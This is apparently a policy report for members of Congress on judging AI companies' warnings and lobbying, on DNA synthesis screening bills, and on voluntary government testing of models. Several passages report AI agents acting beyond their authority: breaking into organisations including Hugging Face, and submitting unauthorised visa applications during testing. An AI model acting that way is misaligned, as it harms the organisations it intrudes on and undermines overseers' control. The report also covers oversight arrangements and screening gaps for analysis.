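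An admission also deserves less credit if other people are about to discover the facts anyway. Anthropic's disclosure in late July that its models had broken into three organisations was specific and embarrassing, but it came two weeks after Hugging Face had gone public about its own intrusion, when outsiders were already looking for similar cases.

Since June, companies have known that the government is willing to take a model off the market. Whether or not Anthropic's own statements prompted the export controls, an executive who now tells Congress that a model can break into banks takes a risk that executives did not face in 2023. All else being equal, members should therefore give today's warnings somewhat more weight than the early ones.

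### Agreement among rivals

Competitors have reasons to contradict one another. If Anthropic exaggerated a danger to win a rule that hurt OpenAI, OpenAI would have the knowledge to object. In autumn 2026 there was little sign of this. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, noted in his *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that Amodei, Altman and Musk had all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", which means slowing the development of the most advanced models.

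When two companies give the same warning, how much the second one adds depends on why they agree. Suppose each company is 1.5 times as likely to warn when a danger is real as when it isn't, and a member of Congress initially thinks the danger is 20% likely to be real. The first warning should raise her estimate to 27%. If the companies reached their conclusions independently, the ratios multiply to 2.25, and the second warning should raise her estimate to 36%. If both are warning because the same bill would help them, the second warning adds nothing, and her estimate should stay at 27%.

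The large developers share some interests, and all of them would prefer one federal law to fifty state ones. At the New York City Council's hearing in October, Google's witness, Alice Friend, supported a "comprehensive" federal framework and cited national security, according to a CNBC report that Ya Libnan republished. These shared interests are a reason for caution when companies agree on a remedy. Self-interest is a weaker explanation when they agree on a fact, such as a test result that two of them obtained separately.

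Hearing from a company with a different stake also helps. Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry and would lose from almost any slowdown. Its chief scientist, William Dally, told the Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle". His argument is about whether limits can work, and someone could accept it while believing everything Amodei said about the danger.

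Kokotajlo proposed judging the companies' sincerity by their actions. He thinks their main goal is to automate their own research, and he cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development. He told senators that if the companies are really slowing down, measured progress towards automating research will slow too. If it doesn't, he said, Congress may be looking at "regulatory capture or safetywashing". The test is sensible, but most of the data would have to come from the companies, so a committee would need the right to inspect it.

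### Public words, lobbying and election money

AI companies now spend much more on federal lobbying than they used to. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and Nvidia $2.15 million, each a quarterly record for the company. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) gives first-half totals of $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI, which brings their nine-month totals to $5.64 million and $3.75 million.

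A member may hear that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter. That total comes from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, while the companies' filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to Nvidia reporting under a tax-code definition of lobbying while the other two use the definition in the lobbying law. Older technology companies still spend as much or more. Google, for example, regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

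The filings also list the subjects each company lobbied on. Anthropic's included children's online safety, export controls on AI and the electricity costs of data centres. OpenAI's included cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. The filings don't show which side a company took on each clause of a bill, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026), and the amounts spent don't show that the lobbying worked.

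Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times, in remarks quoted by PYMNTS, that AI companies are lobbying both to deter regulation and to win an industrial policy that supports them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told Infobae that all of the money is on the side of no rules and no accountability. He overstates the case, since Amodei publicly called for mandatory third-party testing in June.

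An aide can partly check a company's testimony by comparing it with the company's lobbying on the bill. Before the company testifies, the committee can request every edit, memo and draft clause that the company or its trade groups have sent to any congressional office about the bill. If an executive warns that models could help terrorists, but the company's lobbyists have asked to strike the clause that lets inspectors see the test results, a member can begin by asking the executive why.

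A narrow antitrust exemption would let AI companies warn each other about a suspicious customer, which has obvious safety value. A broad one might let them agree on how fast to release new products, which could also keep prices high. OpenAI's filing is consistent with either, and only the proposed wording would show which one the company wants.

Election money is harder to link to a particular warning. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. By the autumn of 2025, super PACs promoting policies friendly to AI companies included Leading the Future and more than one backed by Meta. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* compared them with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and argued that there is only weak evidence that Fairshake swung elections. Such a group can still influence legislators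 who fear it will spend against them. Members of Congress should find out whether a company, its executives or its main investors fund one of these groups, and whether that group opposes the kind of law the company says it wants.

### Outside corroboration

An outsider's agreement with a company's warning adds little support if everything he knows about it came from the company. In 2023 Amodei told senators that Anthropic had briefed government officials and private researchers, all of whom found its results "disquieting". They were reacting to Anthropic's study and had not repeated it. He also said that Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, had raised similar concerns in Senate testimony that March. Matheny's testimony is better support if he based his view on separate evidence, and a senator could have asked him whether he did.

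As of December 2026, several organizations that don't sell AI products have done their own measurements, including the UK AI Security Institute, METR and GAO. GAO's findings partly support the companies' warnings. CBS News reported that the details GAO's investigators obtained were not new, but that GAO wrote that chatbots could also suggest methods "that would not have been readily surfaced by basic research".

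Outside investigators often depend on the company for access. Kokotajlo told senators that OpenAI let METR examine only one of several incidents involving its agents and gave it six days on site. When a company cites an outside review, an aide should ask who chose what the reviewers saw and whether the company could block publication.

### How members of both parties have reacted

Alarm about AI is bipartisan. At the July 2023 hearing, Blumenthal wanted a new agency to regulate AI, and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, called for safeguards that would make it "actually good for the American people", TRT World reported.

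Nearly three years later, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics, which the Associated Press described in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would pass sensible guardrails. Many members said Anthropic's claims about Mythos worried them. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one panellist's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI companies.

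Members disagree more about what to do. In September, after the leaders of several companies called for a slower pace, CNBC collected reactions in a story that Formosa Deportiva republished as *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, said, "Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping." Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted decisive action to slow development. House Democrats led by Sam Liccardo of California asked Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session until it made progress on safeguards. Johnson refused and said that hasty regulation would make the United States lose the race with China.

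Gallego and Jeffries both treated the warnings almost as a confession. Johnson did not dispute them but pointed to the drawbacks of acting. Hawley differs from all three in believing the companies about the danger while distrusting what they ask for. "They want to write all the regulations," he complained at a hearing on 30 September, as LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. He rejected an antitrust exemption and announced plans with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, for a bill to hold developers liable when their agents hack someone. The practical advantage of his approach is that a member can accept good evidence from a company without accepting the company's bill.

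### Witnesses from outside the companies

Hawley, who chairs a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee, invited no current employee of a frontier developer as a main witness that day. LaCasse describes testimony from Kokotajlo, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm, and Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research.

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. His willingness to lose the money is good evidence that he believes what he says, but he could still be wrong, and his inside knowledge of OpenAI is two years old. He now leads a small nonprofit that forecasts AI's future, so his standing depends on its forecasts.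 He puts the chance that companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%.

Hobbhahn wanted Congress to require developers to give independent researchers the same access as employees. Apollo might well get some of that work, so he has a commercial interest too, although a much smaller one than a frontier developer's. Ohm's proposals on liability would bring him no such business. Hobbhahn, Ohm and Kokotajlo all spoke mainly about AI agents acting without authority, so a member who wanted to know whether a chatbot can help a terrorist make a pathogen would have learned little from them.

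The researchers Senator Bernie Sanders convened on 16 September had the same emphasis. He invited senators of both parties to an hour with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, and no speaker from a major AI company was on the programme, according to Stan. Cotra had investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, which gave her experience that most outsiders lack. Hinton and Tegmark are well-known advocates of caution, and Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for it. Leaving out the companies removed one source of bias, but the programme included nobody to argue that the danger is overstated.

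Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties witness at the House hearing in June, studies surveillance and the government's use of technology. Someone with that background can explain what it would mean for a company to monitor millions of private conversations or demand identification from its users. Company witnesses have less reason to raise the drawbacks of such measures. Guariglia's expertise does not cover whether a model's advice on growing a virus is correct, so a committee should ask somebody else that question.

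Some sceptics call the whole discussion marketing. Leach cites the linguist Emily Bender, who calls "AI" a marketing term and argues that the industry routinely overstates what its products can do. They mainly criticise the promised benefits, but the argument also applies to warnings, because a company that says its model could help to build a weapon is also saying that the model is powerful. This would explain why companies so often describe dangers vaguely and without figures.

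A warning can be good marketing and still be true. The hearings Leach studied, from 2023 and 2024, also came before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, which did little to help sell them. Bender and her co-author Alex Hanna ask for extraordinary evidence to match extraordinary claims, and a committee can apply that standard without judging anyone's motives. A sceptic is especially useful on a panel with a company scientist, because members can ask each of them what result would change their mind.

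### Protection for employees who contradict their company

A company's own employees are best able to say whether its warnings are honest. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws are of little use to them because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worries AI researchers is still legal. Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to her objection, but she disputes its account.

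Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) sets out its terms. It would shield current and former employees and independent contractors from retaliation if they report either of two things:

- a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology, including a foreign power
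- a violation, which covers breaches of federal law on AI and also a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety

The worker would need only a reasonable belief that the problem exists. The part about public safety fills the gap in existing law, because an employee could report a dangerous test result that the company had ignored, even if ignoring it was legal.

The bill has support from both parties, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is a co-sponsor. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, but it remains pending. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A discussion draft that Obernolte released in June with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would also protect whistleblowers, according to Mondaq's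 *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

As Legal 500 describes it, the bill would do more to expose hidden dangers than exaggerated ones. Suppose an engineer knows that her chief executive showed senators only the one successful run out of twenty. She would not be reporting a security weakness or an ignored danger, and it is unclear whether misleading Congress would count as a breach of a federal law on AI. Sponsors could add a clause protecting employees who tell a committee that their company's statements to Congress are materially false or misleading, whether those statements understate or overstate the danger of its models.

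## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

In June 2026 the heads of rival AI companies jointly asked Congress to require sellers of made-to-order DNA to check what they are selling and to whom. A member of Congress who distrusts the executives can still judge the proposal on its merits, because biosecurity experts were recommending it long before AI chatbots became a concern.

### The executives' letter

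Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), organised the open letter and published it late on 3 June, according to GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists more than 100 signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang of Meta, but nobody signed for SpaceXAI.

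The signatories want a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA or RNA to compare each order with sequences of concern, verify that the customer is legitimate before shipping, and keep a record of the order. Makers of machines that produce DNA would have to screen too. The records would help investigators trace a dangerous sequence that got through screening, and the signatories think people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know it is traceable. They asked Congress to act "this session" and suggested that states consider requirements too. The session is almost over, and Congress has not passed a mandate.

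*AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) presented the letter as a warning that AI is making bioweapons too easy to design and create. The signatories were more careful. They repeated the claim that AI outperforms virologists, which is true of written tests, but they called the evidence about present threats "genuinely mixed" and wrote that the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI.

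The list of names supports that last point. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, signed, as did Drew Endy, the Stanford biologist who thinks chatbots have added little to biological risk so far. So did executives of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, which make synthetic DNA. Their support counts for more than the AI executives' because their companies would have to comply with the law. But suppliers that already screen orders would also benefit if their cheaper competitors had to start.

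The letter targets suppliers because a model can help someone design a pathogen but can't produce one. Someone still has to turn the design into physical material, and ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes DNA suppliers as one of the few chokepoints in that process. Screening orders works whichever model the customer used, including a downloaded one, and even if the customer used only a textbook. A supplier also has better evidence than a chatbot company, because it can examine the sequence being ordered, while the chatbot company may have only a question that a student could also ask.

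### How a supplier screens an order

A customer usually orders DNA online by submitting its sequence, a string of letters that stand for nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA. Software compares the sequence with databases of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. A match doesn't prove that the order is dangerous, because harmless organisms share some stretches of DNA with harmful ones, and a vaccine researcher may need a piece of a real virus.

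The supplier also checks the customer. It tries to confirm that the person is who he claims to be, that his institution exists and that the order makes sense for the work done there. If either check leaves a doubt, a trained employee examines the order and may ask the customer what it is for. The supplier then ships, delays or refuses the order and keeps the record.

Human review is a large part of the cost of screening. Suppose a supplier fills 100,000 harmless orders a year and its software wrongly flags 1% of them. Its staff would have to examine 1,000 orders. At half an hour each, that would take 500 hours, or about a quarter of one employee's year. If the software wrongly flagged 5%, the work would require more than one full-time employee.

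Benchtop synthesisers make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the sequence. The machine, or software it connects to, has to check the sequence before synthesis starts.

### What federal rules now require

Scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, which showed that the technology could be used for harm as well as research. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private groups then developed screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily. Suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to set common safeguards, and the federal government issued guidance in 2010.

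The White House made that guidance a condition of federal research funding on 29 April 2024. Under its Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, laboratories with federal life-science funding were to buy DNA and benchtop machines only from suppliers that followed it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers could choose their own screening software and largely certified their own compliance.

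In an executive order of 5 May 2025, President Trump told agencies to revise or replace the framework. They replaced it on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). NTI is a nonprofit that campaigns for a mandate, and its chief executive signed the June letter.

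The new policy still applies only to recipients of federal life-science funding, who must buy from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier has to:

- run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

NIST, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test the software and the suppliers by simulating attempts to get past them. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that verified software has authorised, apart from limited offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

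The penalties fall on the buyer. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. Endy welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much so quickly, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*.

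Screening remains voluntary for everyone else. A company that sells only to privately funded customers can ignore the policy and undercut suppliers that follow it. A later administration could rewrite the policy without Congress's approval.

### The bills before Congress

The most detailed proposal is Senate bill S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced it on 29 January 2026. It covers anyone who makes synthetic DNA or RNA and sells it to people in the United States, and anyone, including resellers, who sells them equipment to make it. It applies whether or not the customer has federal money.

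The Commerce Department would have a year to issue rules requiring these companies to screen sequences and customers. The department would keep the list of sequences of concern, with a fast procedure for additions, and review the rules at least every two years. Auditors would check past orders and run adversarial tests at random intervals, which probably means placing suspicious orders to see what the supplier does. A supplier that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem before losing its approval. The Attorney General could then sue for an injunction or for damages of up to $500,000 from an individual and $750,000 from a company.

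Several parts of the text need work:

- It contains no explicit duty to keep records, although the executives' letter asks for one in its title. Audits would be hard without records, so the Commerce Department might require them anyway, but a supplier could challenge that in court.
- It doesn't specify whether the $750,000 limit applies to each violation or to all of them together. A large supplier could treat a single payment of that size as a cost of doing business.
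- The clause on lawsuits refers to a grace period in subsection (a)(5)(C), which does not exist. The grace period is in (a)(5)(B).
- It replaces older voluntary federal guidelines but doesn't expressly override state law.

The last point may soon matter in California, where Assembly Bill 1864 would set similar requirements. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, one of the letter's signatories credits California for acting but argues that companies could easily route orders around a patchwork of state rules.

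S. 3741 went to the Senate Commerce Committee. AIP's tracking page, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, showed no further action as of April. A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Congressional Activities*. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the new Congress, where they would have to introduce it as a new bill.

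A third bill has moved further because it requires less. The House took up the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, H.R. 3029, on 20 July under a procedure that requires a two-thirds vote (Congressional Record, *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, 2026), and the bill went to the Senate the next day. It directs NIST to do research and develop best practices and technical standards. The House Science Committee promoted it as a way to strengthen biosecurity "without regulation". Better standards would make a screening mandate easier to write, but the bill does not require any company to screen orders.

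The table compares the November policy with S. 3741 in five situations.

| Situation | Must the seller screen under the November policy? | Under S. 3741 as introduced? |
|---|---|---|
| A university laboratory with a federal grant orders DNA | Yes | Yes |
| A private American company without federal funding orders DNA | No | Yes |
| An American customer orders from a supplier abroad | Only if the customer has federal funding | Yes, but enforcement would be difficult |
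| A foreign customer orders from an American supplier | Generally no | Unclear if the supplier also sells to Americans; no if it doesn't |
| A laboratory uses a benchtop machine it already owns | No | No, unless a dealer resells the machine |

### Cost to suppliers and laboratories

Screening takes staff time, and a small supplier has fewer orders to spread the cost over. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, counters that several screening tools are free and open-source. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) adds that many leading American firms already meet the standards in S. 3741. Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks have endorsed the bill, according to Senator Tom Cotton's office.

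These replies address software better than labour, since somebody still has to examine the orders that a free program flags. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who signed the letter, expects the November policy to add a great deal to the workload of university biosafety officers, 王 reported. S. 3741 would allow faster review for universities with good records and exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks, which should help if the Commerce Department defines them clearly.

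Large suppliers might also try to shape the rules so that only they can comply. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026), a policy brief from the Johns Hopkins center, lists regulatory capture among the challenges. A committee can reduce this danger by requiring NIST to verify at least one free screening tool, so that no small supplier has to buy a competitor's.

### Suppliers abroad and machines already in use

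An attacker will look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders. If ten suppliers sell the same product and nine screen perfectly, an attacker who chooses at random will be refused nine times in ten, but one who knows which supplier doesn't screen can simply order from it. This is the main argument for replacing voluntary screening with a mandate. It is also the main argument that an American mandate won't be enough, because an attacker could order from a supplier abroad.

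About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. That figure counts companies, not the amount of DNA they sell, and it doesn't show how many already screen orders. S. 3741 would apply to Chinese suppliers' shipments to the United States but not to their sales in third countries. Even for U.S. shipments, collecting damages from a Chinese supplier would be hard.

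Hopkins expects trade to close some of the gap, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet American rules and might then apply them to all their customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand also have screening initiatives. ChinaTalk proposes adding screening to the agenda of the US–China talks on AI, since it would burden neither country much and is relatively easy to verify. All of this is plausible, but it would take years, and an attacker could still order from any supplier that doesn't screen.

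Benchtop machines are a smaller market with a similar problem. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the November policy applies only to new machines, while many older ones are already in laboratories. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back the old ones or offer trade-ins, but doesn't require it. S. 3741 wouldn't solve this either, because it regulates sellers, not owners. Congress could pay for a buy-back, which would probably be easier than making every owner register a machine.

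### How well screening works

In October 2025, a study in *Science* found that some protein sequences redesigned with AI could get past suppliers' screening software in computer tests. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that the researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and that screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared. The episode counts both for and against screening, because the software had a real gap but its makers closed it quickly once researchers found it.

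Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have since tested a new screening algorithm called GED on disguised toxin sequences. It distinguished all of them from harmless sequences without a false alarm, according to the Vietnamese news report *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp* in Tin Tức. The result is encouraging, but real orders are more varied than the researchers' own test data, and attackers may disguise them more inventively.

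Both results describe software, so they don't show what share of dangerous orders suppliers catch. That share also depends on how suppliers check customers and what their staff do with a warning. The random tests in S. 3741 would measure it, but the bill's annual report to Congress only has to include an overview of how many suppliers have passed verification. An aide could add a sentence requiring the Commerce Department to report how many test orders suppliers caught and how many harmless orders they delayed, without naming the suppliers.

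Screening can be useful even if it misses some orders. In the invented case at the beginning of this report, a chatbot raised a person's chance of completing an attack from 0.4% to 1%. If the attack required made-to-order DNA and screening stopped half of such orders, his chance with the chatbot would fall to 0.5%, close to the original 0.4%. This calculation fails if he can obtain the pathogen another way. Gronvall stresses that DNA can be altered in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, and she wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whatever the source of an outbreak.

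### Attacks that screening cannot stop

DNA screening does nothing about explosives, most chemical weapons or attacks on computers. Even a perfect screening law would not have changed any of GAO's four results or kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face. Voting for S. 3741 would not address the concern of a member who is mainly worried about a city's water supply.

Screening is most likely to stop someone working alone without a laboratory or institution behind him, because he has to pass the customer check as well as the sequence check. The state-supported scientists in Anthropic's September report would be harder to stop, since they may have had real institutions to vouch for them and suppliers outside American jurisdiction.

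The letter also contains no demands on the AI developers whose leaders signed it. There are good arguments for screening regardless of the executives' motives, and Amodei has separately called for mandatory testing of AI models. But S. 3741 would expose DNA suppliers to outside audits, surprise tests and damages, and a member of Congress could ask each executive who signed the letter whether his company would accept the same for its models.

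## Relying on voluntary access to new models

AI developers face no federal audits like those S. 3741 would impose on DNA suppliers. The government can still test a new model before its release if the developer agrees, and since June 2026 officials have set up several arrangements for this. A member of Congress could rely on these arrangements while she waits for a statute, or instead of one. Whether that is wise depends on which dangers the tests cover and what officials can do when a model does badly on them.

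### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave three departments 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to design a framework under which developers could voluntarily submit models. The departments were the Treasury, the Defense Department through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

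A developer that takes part can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. It can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and it can work with officials to choose those partners. If a developer planned to release a model to selected partners on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, officials could have it from 1 September, two months before the public.

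Only hacking ability makes a model "covered" under the order. A model that could guide a beginner through growing a virus but was poor at breaking into computers would not be covered. The best general-purpose models tend to be good at both, so the NSA would probably see them anyway. But the order doesn't direct anyone to test whether they could help with biological or chemical weapons.

Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read as mandating any "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer that ignores the framework breaks no rule in it.

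The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate finding and patching software flaws. It opened in mid-July. For a member worried about hospitals, the clearinghouse may do more good than the testing, because patching a flaw keeps every attacker from using it, including one with a downloaded model that no official saw.

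### The unpublished framework

On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies agreed to the finished framework, which officials brought to a meeting at the White House. The administration did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, pieced together its contents from other reports and unnamed sources. The framework apparently applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but one source told her that officials had not clearly defined either condition.

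Developers are to submit a model as close to launch-ready as possible. Testing late lets evaluators examine the product customers will get, including its safeguards. But by then the developer has planned a launch and has more to lose from a delay.

The framework appears not to cover models whose weights anyone can download. That is an odd choice for preventing attacks, since developers can't recall those models. Smaller companies object because they fear customers will prefer closed models that seem to carry government approval.

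While officials review a model, it is supposed to stay in a high-security environment with limited access even for the developer's own staff. Companies often use a model internally long before they sell it, and Nolan notes that an unreleased model was involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. But the restriction would last at most 30 days, and a company could use the model internally for months before it begins.

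Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. The text was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Congress could lose one of its few independent sources, the UK AI Security Institute, which has tested American models before release.

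Keeping the NSA's benchmark classified is defensible, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. The case for keeping the deadlines and definitions secret is weaker. A committee chair could ask for the whole text in a closed briefing and a public version of everything except the benchmark.

### CAISI's testing agreements

The civilian route to new models is through CAISI, and it matters most for biological and chemical weapons because the June order leaves them out. Under President Biden, leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the new division of the Commerce Department, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, a November Associated Press story in La Nación. With such access, British and American government researchers found flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards.

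The protection the agreements give depends on their wording, so a committee should obtain them. It needs to know whether each company must hand over every major model or may choose which ones, whether the tests cover biological, chemical and cyber risks separately, and whether CAISI may test a model with its safeguards off. GAO could collect the same documents in an audit of CAISI.

Generous agreements would help little if CAISI lacked the staff to use them. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Repeating the laboratory trial with 153 novices, which cost $1.9 million, would use nearly a fifth of CAISI's annual funding. CAISI's director lost his job within days of his appointment in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent agency now fills in. The administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation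 and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear officials will soften findings to please the industry, others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money, and both could happen. The more definite harm is the loss of the public reports, which a congressional aide could compare with a company's system card.

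### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. The Associated Press named Sam Altman as OpenAI's signatory instead. Trump called the promises "morally binding", but they appear to have no legal force.

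Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that reports to him and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management.

On 3 December the Force and the companies set deadlines for the accord's "four central goals" (Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The dates in the table come from CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

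| Commitment | Deadline | What an aide should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on models' behaviour | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 | Who decides whether the standards are strict enough? |
| An internal team that monitors model safety | 31 December 2026 | Can the team stop a release? |
| An external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Who pays the auditor, and who reads the findings? |
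| An independent board committee that reviews compliance | The companies "will aim" to have it meet by 31 January 2027 | What must the company do if the committee finds a breach? |

The companies had four weeks to hire auditors, so meeting the December deadline will show only that they have signed contracts. Kupor has suggested that auditors might report to corporate boards and that the government could verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Under that arrangement, Congress might not see an audit unless it asked for one.

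The controls are meant mainly to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This wording describes AI agents acting without authority more than terrorists using AI. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) gives a fuller version of the White House's statement, which mentions biosecurity as well as cybersecurity. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so an aide should get the wording from the White House.

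The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and recommend what the government should do. Counted from 4 October, that period ends on 1 February 2027, when Democrats will already control Congress. At its first meeting, the Force commissioned the president's science advisers to study three subjects, including biosecurity, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Under its charter, the Force is to propose ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*.

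Clayton talks more like a regulator than the charter suggests. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* reported that he wants the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat" and is considering mandatory incident reports. He gave the example of Anthropic's agents, which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing in the summer. The administration told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and patch their systems.

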